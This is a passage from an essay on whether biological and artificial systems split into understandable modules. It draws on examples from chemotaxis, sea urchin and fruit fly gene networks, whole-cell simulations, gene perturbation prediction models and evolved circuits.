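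An ablation experiment could easily miss such functions. If a researcher removed the proofreading step and checked only whether the ribosome still made protein, the step might look unnecessary. But these examples don't show that every odd feature of a cell has a purpose.

### The function has to come first

Ma and colleagues had to define adaptation with two numbers before they could count the networks that adapt. Araujo and Liotta's theorem likewise applies only after someone has chosen an input and an output. These choices were easy for chemotaxis because biologists had watched bacteria adapt long before they understood how. Without knowing what a group of genes is for, biologists cannot use this argument to narrow down its possible designs.

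The function also has to be demanding for robustness to narrow the choice of designs. In Ma and colleagues' search, the most common behaviour by far was a simple shift of the output to a new level. A great many designs can do this, so if a cell needs nothing more, robustness gives little reason to expect a familiar one.

Robust properties, though, are easier to explain. Barkai and Leibler argued that biologists should be able to find the principles behind such properties without measuring every molecular detail, because the properties hardly depend on the details. Thompson and Layzell had no such advantage with their chip's timer, which depended on a physical property they could not identify. Even in *E. coli*, the advantage applies only to the exactness of adaptation. Predicting how long a bacterium takes to adapt would still require measuring its enzymes.

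The scheme also doesn't determine which molecules carry it out. In *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Rao, Kirby and Arkin (2004) compared *E. coli* with *Bacillus subtilis*, which behaves almost identically and shares five chemotaxis proteins with it. Their models of the two species have the same core control strategy but different wiring. Attractants reduce the activity of a key enzyme in *E. coli* but increase it in *B. subtilis*. Without the protein CheY, *E. coli* only swims straight, while *B. subtilis* only tumbles. A biologist who knew the control strategy and the list of proteins could still predict the opposite of what deleting a gene actually does.

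The human body also uses integral feedback, with different parts. Alon explains that it keeps blood glucose near 5 millimoles per litre by changing the number of beta cells, the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. They slowly multiply when glucose is high and die off when it is low, so their number plays the role of x. But a mutant cell that senses more glucose than there is would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue. As a defence against such mutants, beta cells die when they sense extremely high glucose. If glucose really does get that high, healthy cells die too, insulin falls and glucose rises further. This is how Alon explains type 2 diabetes. The equations for integral feedback would not have predicted this failure, because it comes from the defence against mutants.

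## Do the gene networks that build embryos split into separate modules?

Unlike the networks that adapt, which have one job, the gene networks that build an animal have many. An embryo's cells carry essentially the same genes, yet some must become skeleton and others gut or muscle, each in the right place. Transcription factors switch one another on and off until each group of cells has its own combination of active factors. If each step used its own set of genes, biologists could study the steps one at a time. The sea urchin's network comes fairly close to this arrangement. The fruit fly's gap genes do not divide up this way, but biologists have still explained much of their behaviour.

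### Mapping the sea urchin's network

Eric Davidson's group at Caltech mapped the genes that form the lower part of the sea urchin embryo. When the embryo begins to swim, the cells in this part are arranged in concentric rings. A few small cells at the centre are surrounded by 16 cells that will make the skeleton. The next ring has about 30 future mesoderm cells, which give rise to muscle, pigment and immune cells, and the ring outside it has about as many future gut cells. The whole embryo has at least 15 cell types by gastrulation, when it starts to fold inwards (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016, *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins*).

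Davidson, Rast and colleagues (2002), in *A Provisional Regulatory Gene Network for Specification of Endomesoderm*, began with a guess at the network, based on what embryologists already knew. They then disrupted the embryo in five ways: they injected synthetic strands that stop a cell from making a particular protein, turned some transcription factors into repressors, forced genes on in the wrong cells, and blocked each of two signalling pathways. After each disruption they measured the messenger RNA of the other genes in the network and ignored any change smaller than threefold.

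If blocking gene A lowers the output of gene B, then A activates B, but perhaps only through other genes. A direct link requires a site near B on the DNA where A's protein can attach, so the researchers could test each proposed direct link by looking for such a site. By 2002 the network had over 40 genes. Some of the measurements came from one batch of embryos at one time, and the threefold cutoff would have missed weak links.

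### Subcircuits with named jobs

Davidson (2010), in *Emerging properties of animal gene regulatory networks*, divided this network and others into subcircuits, each with its own wiring and function. He left out the coherent feed-forward loop that Alon's group had studied, because it appears in so many contexts that it has no single function in development.

One of his subcircuits, the double-negative gate, turns a set of genes on in one region and keeps them off everywhere else. A repressor present throughout the embryo holds the genes off, but in one region a second repressor shuts down the first, so the genes there can switch on. In the sea urchin, the second repressor is Pmar1, and it acts in the cells that will form the skeleton. If this explanation is right, putting Pmar1 in every cell should turn the whole embryo into skeleton-forming cells, and this happens in real embryos.

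The starting signals soon fade, so another subcircuit keeps the cells committed, using two or three genes that activate one another. Davidson wrote that biologists could confidently expect to find such a loop just after the starting signals in any early embryo. He listed examples from the lamprey's neural crest, the eye lens and the heart. Other subcircuits send signals to neighbouring cells or repress the genes for alternative fates. Davidson drew the skeleton network, which has 24 regulatory genes, as layers of boxes, each representing one subcircuit.

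The mesoderm and gut genes are an especially clear example of separate functional modules. Early on, both sets are active in the same cells, but a different signal activates each set, and neither set affects the other. The cells then divide, and only one ring of daughter cells keeps receiving the mesoderm signal.

The same job also seems to require similar wiring in distantly related species. *Properties of developmental gene regulatory networks* (Davidson and Levine, 2008) compares fly and sea urchin subcircuits that have similar structures but consist of unrelated genes.

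The network itself is less neatly divided than these boxes. *Assessing regulatory information in developmental gene regulatory networks* (2017), also from Davidson's group, describes the sea urchin's subcircuits as "intertwined and overlapping". The subcircuits have separate jobs, but a biologist could not cut the diagram into pieces that share no genes or links.

### An embryo as a list of if-then rules

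A network diagram can be too incomplete to explain development even when the jobs of its subcircuits are known. To test whether the diagram was complete enough, Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned it into a computer model. They gave each of about 50 genes a rule such as "A is on if B and C were on three hours ago and D was off two hours ago." The model also included the cells' positions, so that a signal could reach only neighbouring cells. They set the starting conditions and ran the model hour by hour through the first 30 hours of development.

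Davidson (2013), in *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, reports that the model matched real embryos in 130 of 132 combinations of 33 genes and four regions. Very few of its 2,772 hour-by-hour predictions were seriously wrong. In the two main failures, the model switched one gene on in an extra region and kept another on for too long, probably because the diagram lacks some links.

The researchers knew the expression patterns when they worked out the rules, which could make such a close match suspicious. But they took the three-hour delay from a 2003 calculation based on measured rates of protein and RNA production, rather than choosing it to make the model fit. When they changed the delay to four hours, the predictions no longer matched the observed patterns.

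The researchers also simulated three interventions. In one, they removed the signal Delta from the skeleton cells, and the neighbouring cells kept gut genes on instead of becoming mesoderm, as in real embryos. This is only a modest success, because experiments that blocked this pathway had helped to build the network. In another, they simulated Pmar1 in every cell and again got the right result.

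The third intervention, a harder test, simulated a 1935 experiment by Sven Hörstadius. He moved future skeleton cells to the top of an embryo, where they made the surrounding cells form a complete second gut. Peter and colleagues gave the cells at the top of their simulated embryo the molecules that start the skeleton programme. Three rings of cells formed around them, with the gene activity of mesoderm and of the two parts of the gut in the correct order. The rules had been worked out from cells in their normal places, so this result is good evidence that the rules capture how the cells influence one another.

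However, all three outcomes were known in advance. According to The Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012), the model also made new predictions, such as which additional genes would change without Delta, but nobody had tested them yet. Three interventions is also a small number. A similar model of the fly's mesoderm, described in *Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Can Formally Explain Mesoderm Specification*, reproduces the main features of over twenty mutants.

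A much simpler model of the sea urchin supports the idea that groups of genes can act as units. *Regulatory logic and pattern formation in the early sea urchin embryo* describes a search of every possible two-node network, where each node could stand for several genes. Only one of these networks could turn two starting cell types into the three bands of tissue.

### A switch made of two genes

On-off rules work well when genes are clearly on or off, but less well when protein levels change gradually and the boundaries between regions move, as happens with the fly's gap genes. For systems like this, biologists use dynamical explanations, the kind that Thompson and Layzell recommended for circuits that may have no functional parts. These explanations describe the states a system can settle into, how it reaches them and what would change the set of possible states.

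Two genes that repress each other make a simple example. Davidson describes such pairs in blood-forming cells, where they decide, for instance, whether a young cell becomes one kind of white blood cell or another. Let x and y be the concentrations of the two proteins, and a the highest rate at which the cell can make either:

dx/dt = a/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = a/(1 + x²) − y

The concentrations stop changing when x(1 + y²) = a and y(1 + x²) = a. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

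(x − y)(1 − xy) = 0,

so either x = y or xy = 1. If xy = 1, the first equation becomes x + y = a. Two different positive numbers whose product is 1 always add up to more than 2, so these unequal states exist only if a is greater than 2.

Suppose a = 2.5. The cell can then rest at x = 2 and y = 0.5, or at x = 0.5 and y = 2. Both states are stable, meaning that the cell returns to them after a small disturbance. The cell can also balance at x = y ≈ 1.1, but this state is unstable. If x gets slightly ahead, it represses y more strongly, which weakens y's repression of x, and the lead grows. The path that the concentrations follow is called a trajectory. Every trajectory that starts with x above y ends at x = 2, and every one that starts with y above x ends at y = 2, so the final state shows which protein started ahead.

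If a falls below 2, the two unequal states disappear and the cell forgets. So a = 2 is a tipping point, a value at which a small change in conditions changes the set of stable states. (Mathematicians call it a bifurcation.)

This also shows why ablation can mislead. If a researcher removes y, x rises to 2.5 regardless of the cell's history. Removing y erases the memory, even though the memory was a property of x and y together.

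The switch also depends on the squares in the equations. If x and y replace x² and y², there is only one resting state whatever the value of a. Davidson complained that modellers often assume very steep repression because they need it to get a switch, not because anyone has measured it.

### The fly's gap genes

The gap genes divide the trunk of the fly embryo into broad bands, which later genes refine into segments. The main ones are *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. Proteins from the mother, including Bicoid and Caudal, vary in concentration from head to tail and start the pattern. The gap genes then sharpen it by repressing one another.

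Papatsenko and Levine (2011), in *The Drosophila Gap Gene Network Is Composed of Two Parallel Toggle Switches*, proposed dividing the network into two fairly independent halves, each centred on a pair of genes that repress each other. In *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, Verd, Monk and Jaeger agree that strong mutual repression sets up the basic arrangement of bands. But towards the tail, the bands also move forwards as the embryo develops. This movement depends on weaker links between the pairs, such as those from *knirps* to *Krüppel* and from *Krüppel* to *hunchback*, so treating the pairs as separate modules would leave it out.

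Verd and colleagues looked for modules in the network's behaviour instead. They started with a model fitted to measured protein levels in a row of 41 nuclei and removed one gene at a time. At most positions, one of the four genes made almost no difference.

| Distance from the head end | Genes needed | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Several stable states; boundaries stay still |
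| 49–59% | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Changes from still to moving boundaries at 52% |
| 61–75% | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | One stable state; boundaries move forwards |

All three trios have the same wiring, known as an AC/DC circuit. In the middle trio, *knirps* represses *Krüppel*, *Krüppel* represses *hunchback*, and *hunchback* represses *knirps*. Each gene in this ring indirectly represses itself after a delay, which tends to cause oscillation. But *knirps* also represses *hunchback*, so those two genes form a switch like the one above. The strength of each link and the levels of the mother's proteins determine whether the circuit oscillates or acts as a switch.

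In front of the 52% point, each nucleus settles into one of several stable states, so the boundaries stay where they are. Behind it, each nucleus expresses one gap gene after another. Neighbouring nuclei are at slightly different stages of this sequence, so the bands of expression move forwards even though the nuclei don't move.

The model can also explain how much the tipping point varies. The tipping point lies where Bicoid falls to about 15 units on the model's scale. Bicoid levels typically vary by about 15% between embryos, enough to change the behaviour only of nuclei between 51% and 53%. This range agrees with the variation seen in real embryos. Changing the level of Caudal in the model does not move the tipping point.

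In another fly, *Megaselia abdita*, the tipping point lies much further forward, at about 40%. This species seems to have more Bicoid, which on its own should move the point backwards. But *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly in *M. abdita*, and strengthening that link in the model moves the tipping point forwards. Reaching 40% requires at least one more change to the model, such as stronger repression of *giant* by *hunchback*.

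Davidson argued in 2010 that adjusting a model's unknown numbers until it gives the expected result is partly circular. He thought earlier models of the gap genes had mostly confirmed what biologists already believed. The comparison with *M. abdita* is a partial answer to this objection, since Verd and colleagues fitted their model only to the fruit fly. But they already knew where the tipping point was in *M. abdita*, and their models of that species were too poor for a direct comparison.

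The trios work well as functional modules over most of the trunk, but they are not perfect substitutes for the whole network. The rear trio stops matching the full model beyond 63%, perhaps because a fourth trio takes over near the tail. Even where the middle and rear trios follow nearly the same trajectories as the full model, the stable states behind those trajectories can differ in type.

### How common is shared wiring?

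A simulation study suggests that the gap genes are not a rare exception. In *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) looked for circuits that could do two jobs in a row of 33 cells. In lateral induction, an active cell activates its neighbours, so activity spreads along the row. In lateral inhibition, active cells keep their neighbours inactive, which produces an alternating pattern. An outside signal determined which job the circuit did.

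A survey of all 1,200 ways to wire two genes, each tested with 10 million sets of reaction strengths, found 584 that could do lateral induction and 632 that could do lateral inhibition. Circuits that could do both were either hybrid or emergent. Hybrid circuits overlay two simpler circuits, one for each job. Emergent circuits cannot be fully divided this way and are harder to understand. The emergent circuits were just as robust as the hybrids, so a need for robustness alone would not lead evolution to the more understandable kind.

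We can't infer from the study how common emergent circuits are in nature, because Jiménez and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits in which both jobs use every gene, and two genes leave little room for separate parts. Verd and colleagues class the gap genes as strongly emergent. But Jiménez and colleagues use the AC/DC circuit as an example of partial overlap, because its switch and its oscillator share genes but do not rely on all the same links. Whether a circuit counts as divisible can therefore depend on whether we divide its genes or its links.

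Davidson hoped that a short list of subcircuits would be enough to explain development, because a subcircuit's wiring would reveal its function. Payne and Wagner's simulations cast doubt on this as a general rule. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* reports that, for each of 64 simple functions, at least 60% of the 104 possible three-gene wiring patterns could perform it. But the proportion fell quickly when a circuit had to perform several functions. Wiring may therefore reveal more about networks with many functions, like those in embryos, than about networks with one.

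Evolution can also change a gene network's wiring without changing its function. Yeast cells come in two mating types, **a** and α, and certain genes must be on only in **a** cells. In 2006 Annie Tsong and colleagues reported that different yeasts do this in opposite ways. In some species, **a** cells make an activator that turns the genes on. In baker's yeast, the genes are on by default and α cells make a repressor that turns them off. In *Protein modularity, cooperative binding, and hybrid regulatory states underlie transcriptional network diversification* (2012), Baker, Booth and colleagues traced how repression replaced the ancestral activation.

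As with the two bacteria's chemotaxis systems, knowing the shared logic is not enough to predict what deleting a gene will do. Deleting the activator turns the genes off in **a** cells, while deleting the repressor in baker's yeast turns them on in α cells.

Rewiring does not always preserve behaviour. *Transcriptional rewiring over evolutionary timescales changes quantitative and qualitative properties* describes changes in how yeasts control their genes for digesting the sugar galactose. The genes still respond to galactose, but the rewiring changed both the nature and the strength of the response.

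### Simulated agents and recurrent networks

Dynamical explanation has also worked for artificial systems with no obvious modules. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer evolved small neural networks to control simulated agents, one of which moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. An engineer might have given this agent one part to recognise the shape and another to choose a movement, but the evolutionary process didn't require these tasks to be separate.

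*May We Have Your Attention*, by Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer, describes how Beer analysed such an agent at three levels. He first studied the agent and its surroundings as one system, then each separately, along with the influences between them, and finally the neurons that produce the agent's side of the behaviour. This analysis still divides up the problem, but the divisions don't have to match separate groups of neurons. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praised it as a way to build intuition about behaviour that at first seems to need explaining in terms of separate subtasks.

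Beer's networks were small. In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to analyse larger recurrent neural networks, in which the activity at each step feeds into the next. If h is the list of all the units' activities, x is a constant input and F is the rule that gives the next activity, their method looks for values of h that minimise

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖².

When q is zero, the network is at a fixed point, where its activity stays the same from one step to the next. The researchers then calculate whether a small push in each direction would fade or grow. For example, a network that remembers three independent yes-or-no answers needs 2³ = 8 stable states, and this method can find them even if every unit takes part in all eight.

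*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that the method has revealed a few simple structures in networks that store bits, generate waves or make context-dependent decisions. Networks trained on the same task often have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, so the arrangement is a better description of how they work than the weights are. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that networks trained on many tasks reuse such dynamical patterns across tasks.

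This agreement between networks may come partly from how people train them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes different solutions to the same tasks, which ordinary training tends to miss because it favours simple ones. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies Sussillo and Barak's search to networks that switch between rhythms, and finds that they switch in more than one way. Two networks with the same behaviour can therefore have different dynamics.

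### What a dynamical explanation is good for

A dynamical explanation can meet the first two grades of understanding without any structural modules. The gap gene model provides much more than a list of essential genes. It predicts which nuclei will be sensitive to a change in Bicoid. It also predicts that strengthening *Krüppel*'s repression of *hunchback* will move the tipping point, while changing *knirps*'s repression of *Krüppel* will have little effect.

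Rebuilding is harder, but it has worked for very simple systems. In 2000, Timothy Gardner, Charles Cantor and James Collins built a working two-gene switch in *E. coli*, guided by equations much like the ones above. For a larger system, an engineer can know the required stable states without knowing which parts or weights would produce them.

To rule out a failure, we need to know every state the system could reach. A few lines of algebra are enough to find all the resting states of the two-gene switch. In a large network, a computer has to search for them from chosen starting points and may miss some. The 2026 rhythm study used six starting points for each rhythm, all at or very near the network's average activity. That is reasonable for explaining a known rhythm, but it would be a poor way to find a harmful state that only a rare input could trigger.

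Sometimes a much simpler argument is enough. The gates in Thompson's chip, for example, keep returning to one known state. An engineer who can show that every trajectory passes through such a state doesn't have to list all the other states.

All of these analyses also need an accurate model of the whole system. A neural network's weights provide one immediately, but Verd and colleagues had to fit their model to detailed measurements of just four genes. They expect the method to work on larger gene networks only where such a model exists.

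## How much of a whole cell can be predicted from its parts?

Bacterial chemotaxis, the arabinose genes and the sea urchin embryo are systems that biologists chose to study and managed to explain. A reader of Wentworth's review objected that a textbook of such successes is a biased sample. Another added that the bias also affects each example, because loops and complicated connections are harder to find than simple links.

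Wentworth replied that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, so a gap in knowledge doesn't show that a system is opaque. He had also called many systems in several fields intractable, and had usually been wrong. This is a fair reason to expect more progress, but it doesn't show how much of a cell biologists can explain. It would be better to count everything in one whole organism, including the parts biologists don't understand yet.

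### The genes that nobody can explain

The organism whose parts are easiest to count is JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2016. They started with a synthetic genome of 901 genes, disabled genes at random to see which the cell could do without, and built a smaller genome from the remaining 473, of which 438 code for proteins. Losing almost any of the 473 genes stops or badly slows the cell's growth.

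Even so, 149 of the 473 genes had no known function in 2016. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* divides them into 84 with only a general description, such as "membrane protein", and 65 with none.

That second group has shrunk slowly. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, started from 56 proteins that still lacked any informative description. They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found likely relatives for 16. If those matches are right, 40 remain, or about 9% of the cell's proteins.

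However, identifying a protein's likely relative does not by itself explain the protein's role in the cell. Five of the 16 look like disabled enzymes because they lack the chemical groups needed for catalysis, yet the cell grows badly or not at all without them. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that in some cases the damage comes from disrupting a neighbouring gene, so the protein itself may not matter. Thompson had a similar difficulty with one of the grey cells on his chip.

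The original screen tested for growth, so it also missed some genes that affect cell shape and division. Cells of JCVI-syn3.0 grow, but they form long filaments and bubbles instead of dividing normally. JCVI reports that restoring normal division required seven genes that had seemed non-essential, five of which had no previously known role.

Larger organisms contain more unexplained genes. *E. coli*, the source of many of Alon's examples, may be the best-studied organism, but according to *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, about a third of its genes lack experimental evidence of function. So the objection to the textbook has some force, although the number of unexplained genes in the minimal cell is slowly falling, which looks more like unfinished work than a barrier.

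### Simulating a cell from birth to division

We can know what each gene in a cell does without knowing how the genes work together. Researchers test their understanding of the whole with models that simulate all the cell's known processes at once. Jonathan Karr and colleagues at Stanford built the first such whole-cell model in 2012, for the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. They simulated 128 cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the results agreed with measured doubling time, chemical composition and gene activity.

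Karr's model also predicted with 79% accuracy which genes the bacterium needs, but a rule that called every gene essential would be almost as accurate. Mushegian and colleagues cite an estimate that 370 of the organism's 476 protein genes are essential, so that rule would be right about 78% of the time. Unlike the rule, the model classified particular genes as dispensable.

The model's wrong predictions were also useful. In 2013 Jayodita Sanghvi and colleagues compared the model's growth rates with those of real mutants. Where the rates differed, they used the model to work out which of its enzyme speeds were probably wrong, and new measurements supported the corrections.

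Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has since modelled JCVI-syn3A, a version of the minimal cell that divides normally. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the cell's entire cycle in three dimensions, including metabolism, DNA replication, growth and division. The simulation reproduces the measured lifetimes of messenger RNA, the number of ribosomes and the distribution of proteins. According to the university's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulated cells divided on average within two minutes of the real 105-minute cycle.

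This is a remarkable achievement, but not all of it is prediction. The researchers repeatedly refined the model against experiments and used data from images of real cells to constrain its growth. Nobody knows how this bacterium separates its two copies of the chromosome, so the model relies partly on an artificial force to push them apart, as ScienceBlog explains. The model also lets only one ribosome read each messenger RNA at a time, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins.

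Particle News reports that the model treats the products of genes whose function is unknown as inert spheres. Deleting one of those genes from the simulation should change very little, but deleting it from the real cell may stop growth. The model can therefore match the timing of a normal cell but wrongly predict the effects of these deletions.

### Working out the wiring from gene activity

Modellers of larger cells often don't know which genes regulate which. To infer this, they can measure the activity of every gene under many conditions and look for genes whose activity rises and falls together. Daniel Marbach and colleagues compared more than 30 such methods in 2012, in a contest called DREAM5. Combining the methods worked better than using any single one. For *E. coli*, the combined list contained about 1,700 regulatory links, and the researchers expected about half to be real. They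 tested 53 new ones in the laboratory and found support for 23. The methods did much worse on yeast.

More data of the same kind would not fully solve this. If the expression of two genes rises together, one may activate the other, or a third gene may activate both. A transcription factor can also become active while the amount of its messenger RNA stays the same.

Interventions should help to separate these cases. CausalBench, a benchmark that Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues published in 2025, uses data from cells in which researchers had switched off individual genes. But on these data, existing methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, although methods that use interventions do better on artificial data. This suggests that the methods, as well as the measurements, are limiting progress.

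### Predicting what a change will do

A biologist might not need to know a cell's wiring if a computer could predict the effect of changing a gene. Several groups have trained neural networks to make such predictions. Some are foundation models, which first learn general patterns from data from millions of cells and then train on the results of particular experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models on human leukaemia cells. The data came from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The comparison was a formula that adds the two separate effects:

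prediction = (level with A raised) + (level with B raised) − (normal level),

with every level on a logarithmic scale. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot predict an interaction, where the combined effect differs from the sum. The neural networks could in principle, but none found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal levels. For single genes whose effects they had not seen, none consistently beat using the average of the training data as the prediction. The most accurate method was a simple linear model that had learned from the same kind of intervention in another cell line. Pretraining on data from large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little.

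Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the problem lies in the usual scores, which often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. With better-calibrated scores on 14 datasets, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, and in some cases also the sum of separate effects.

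The choice of score matters so much because most genes barely respond to any one change. A model that reproduces the normal cell will therefore be close to correct for most genes. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example. Predictions from a model called GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 with the real cells across all genes, but only 0.076 with the changes from normal. Predicting the same average change every time gave a correlation of 0.267 with those changes.

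*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 methods on 25 datasets. Most methods predicted a cell's overall gene expression well but predicted the changes caused by a perturbation poorly. PerturbNet was much better than the others at identifying which genes would respond, and its lists overlapped with the actual ones by 56% on average. No method consistently generalized to new cell types.

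Predictions of how a cell will respond to a perturbation seem to be more accurate when the response resembles those in past experiments. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called STATE became less accurate as a cell's response moved further from those in its training data. The team could estimate this distance from the prediction itself, so researchers have at least some warning of when not to trust it.

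Miller and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that these models learn nothing useful. But the models still can't replace experiments on unfamiliar genes or cells. Their failures are only weak evidence that cells are opaque, since most of these models learn statistical patterns and aren't designed to represent how the cell works.

### Good predictions from badly known numbers

A model of a cell's mechanisms, by contrast, may need thousands of reaction rates that nobody has measured. It can still make an accurate prediction even if most of its values for those rates are inaccurate.

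In the earlier example, a cell makes a protein at a rate b and removes a fraction a of it per minute, so the protein's level settles at b/a. An experiment that measures only this final level determines b/a but not a or b separately. A model in which both are ten times too high would still correctly predict that doubling b doubles the final level, but it would not correctly predict how quickly the protein gets there, because that depends on a.

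Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found a milder version of this in all 17 published models that they examined. Near the best fit, the mismatch between a model and its data grows roughly as

½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where each d is a change in some combination of the model's numbers (on a logarithmic scale) and each λ is how strongly the data respond to that combination. The uncertainty in a combination is proportional to 1/√λ. In these models the λs spread over many powers of ten. If one is a million times larger than another, the data fix the first combination a thousand times more precisely.

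Researchers call the well-fixed combinations of rates stiff and the others sloppy. A prediction that depends only on stiff combinations can be precise even when nearly every individual rate is uncertain. Measuring the rates one at a time is a poor alternative because small errors in many rates can add up to a large error in a stiff combination. The measurements would have to be very precise and nearly complete.

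Modellers don't need to know every rate to build a whole-cell model, but a model that gives the correct division time may still have incorrect rates. It can then fail without warning when an intervention depends on a combination of rates that the original data constrained only weakly.

### Would perfect data be enough?

Many of the failures above would probably disappear if biologists could follow every molecule in a cell and see the result of any intervention they liked. Nobody has such data for a cell, though researchers have something close to it for a trained neural network. With it, biologists could see what the unexplained proteins do and how the chromosomes separate, and could follow one cell before and after a change. Current methods for measuring all of a cell's messenger RNA destroy the cell, and Li and colleagues note that few experiments take measurements at many time points,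 which makes it hard to tell a direct effect from the cell's later adjustments.

Perfect data would not shorten the explanation. The 2026 simulation takes six days to compute a 105-minute cell cycle, so it runs about 80 times slower than the cell. Even if it were right about every molecule, someone watching it would still have to work out why the cell behaves as it does. A perfect simulation would therefore not refute the biologist in Wentworth's story, because the biologist had already allowed for one.

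Interactions are a better guide to how much complexity would remain. If the effects of separate changes usually add up, the single effects explain most of what combinations do. In the leukaemia data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and detected interactions in only 5,035 of the 124,000 cases, or about 4%.

That figure is encouraging, but it probably makes the cell look simpler than it is. In many of the other cases, neither change affects the gene, so the sum is correct only because there were no effects to add. Noise can also hide weak interactions, and the experiment did not test changes to three or more genes.

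Even in the minimal cell, the genes can be paired in about 112,000 ways. Deleting them two at a time would reveal little about how they interact, because deleting just one usually stops or slows the cell's growth. Researchers would have to partly reduce the activity of genes instead, and measure much more than whether the cell survives.

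## When does optimisation produce modules?

The sea urchin's gene network has subcircuits with separate functions, but nobody could see any modules in the wiring of Thompson's chip. Both came from variation and selection, so selection must produce modules only under certain conditions. Researchers have proposed several such conditions and tested most of them by evolving or training small networks with and without each one.

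### Two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers an early explanation of modularity in a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. When the phone rings, he loses only the unit he is working on.

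Suppose the phone rings 1% of the time while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99^1000, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes a unit with probability 0.99^10, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. A more exact count gives a smaller ratio. To get n parts in a row without an interruption, a watchmaker has to place on average

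(0.99^(−n) − 1) / 0.01

parts. That is about 2.3 million for Tempus and, over the 111 units in a watch, about 1,170 for Hora, so the ratio is nearer 2,000. Simon himself warned against taking his number seriously. His point was that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable forms along the way.

The argument holds for systems that form by gathering loose parts. It has little bearing on a genetic algorithm that starts with a complete string of 1,800 bits, or a neural network that has all its weights from the first step of training, because neither falls apart when unfinished.

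Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular designs. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, this is because non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to add a link between two modules that one of them almost always raises the score.

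### Measuring modularity

Most of these experiments measure structural modularity with Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used for their two-halved network. For any division of a network into groups,

Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if the ends were joined at random.

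Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven links in total, and each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36.

Treating all six points as one group gives zero. Researchers normally report the Q of whichever division scores highest.

A high Q doesn't prove that a network has natural parts. Twelve points in a plain ring have no natural boundaries, yet cutting the ring into four arcs of three gives

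Q = 4 × [2/12 − (6/24)²] ≈ 0.42,

which is higher than the score for the triangles. Q is therefore useful mainly for comparing networks of similar size and density.

### Goals that keep switching

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The other was to compute (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W). In some runs the goal stayed fixed, and in others it switched every 20 generations.

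According to Wentworth's summary in *Evolution of Modularity*, the circuits were highly non-modular under a fixed goal, but under the switching goal they evolved modules that matched the parts of the goal. They also reached a given level of performance much faster under the switching goal, even though they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations.

Switching could have this effect by favouring circuits that recover quickly after each switch. The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one gets only half the answers right for the other. A circuit with a separate unit for each xor can recover by changing only the part that combines them, while one without separate units may need many changes at once. The circuits with separate units therefore tend to recover first and leave the most descendants.

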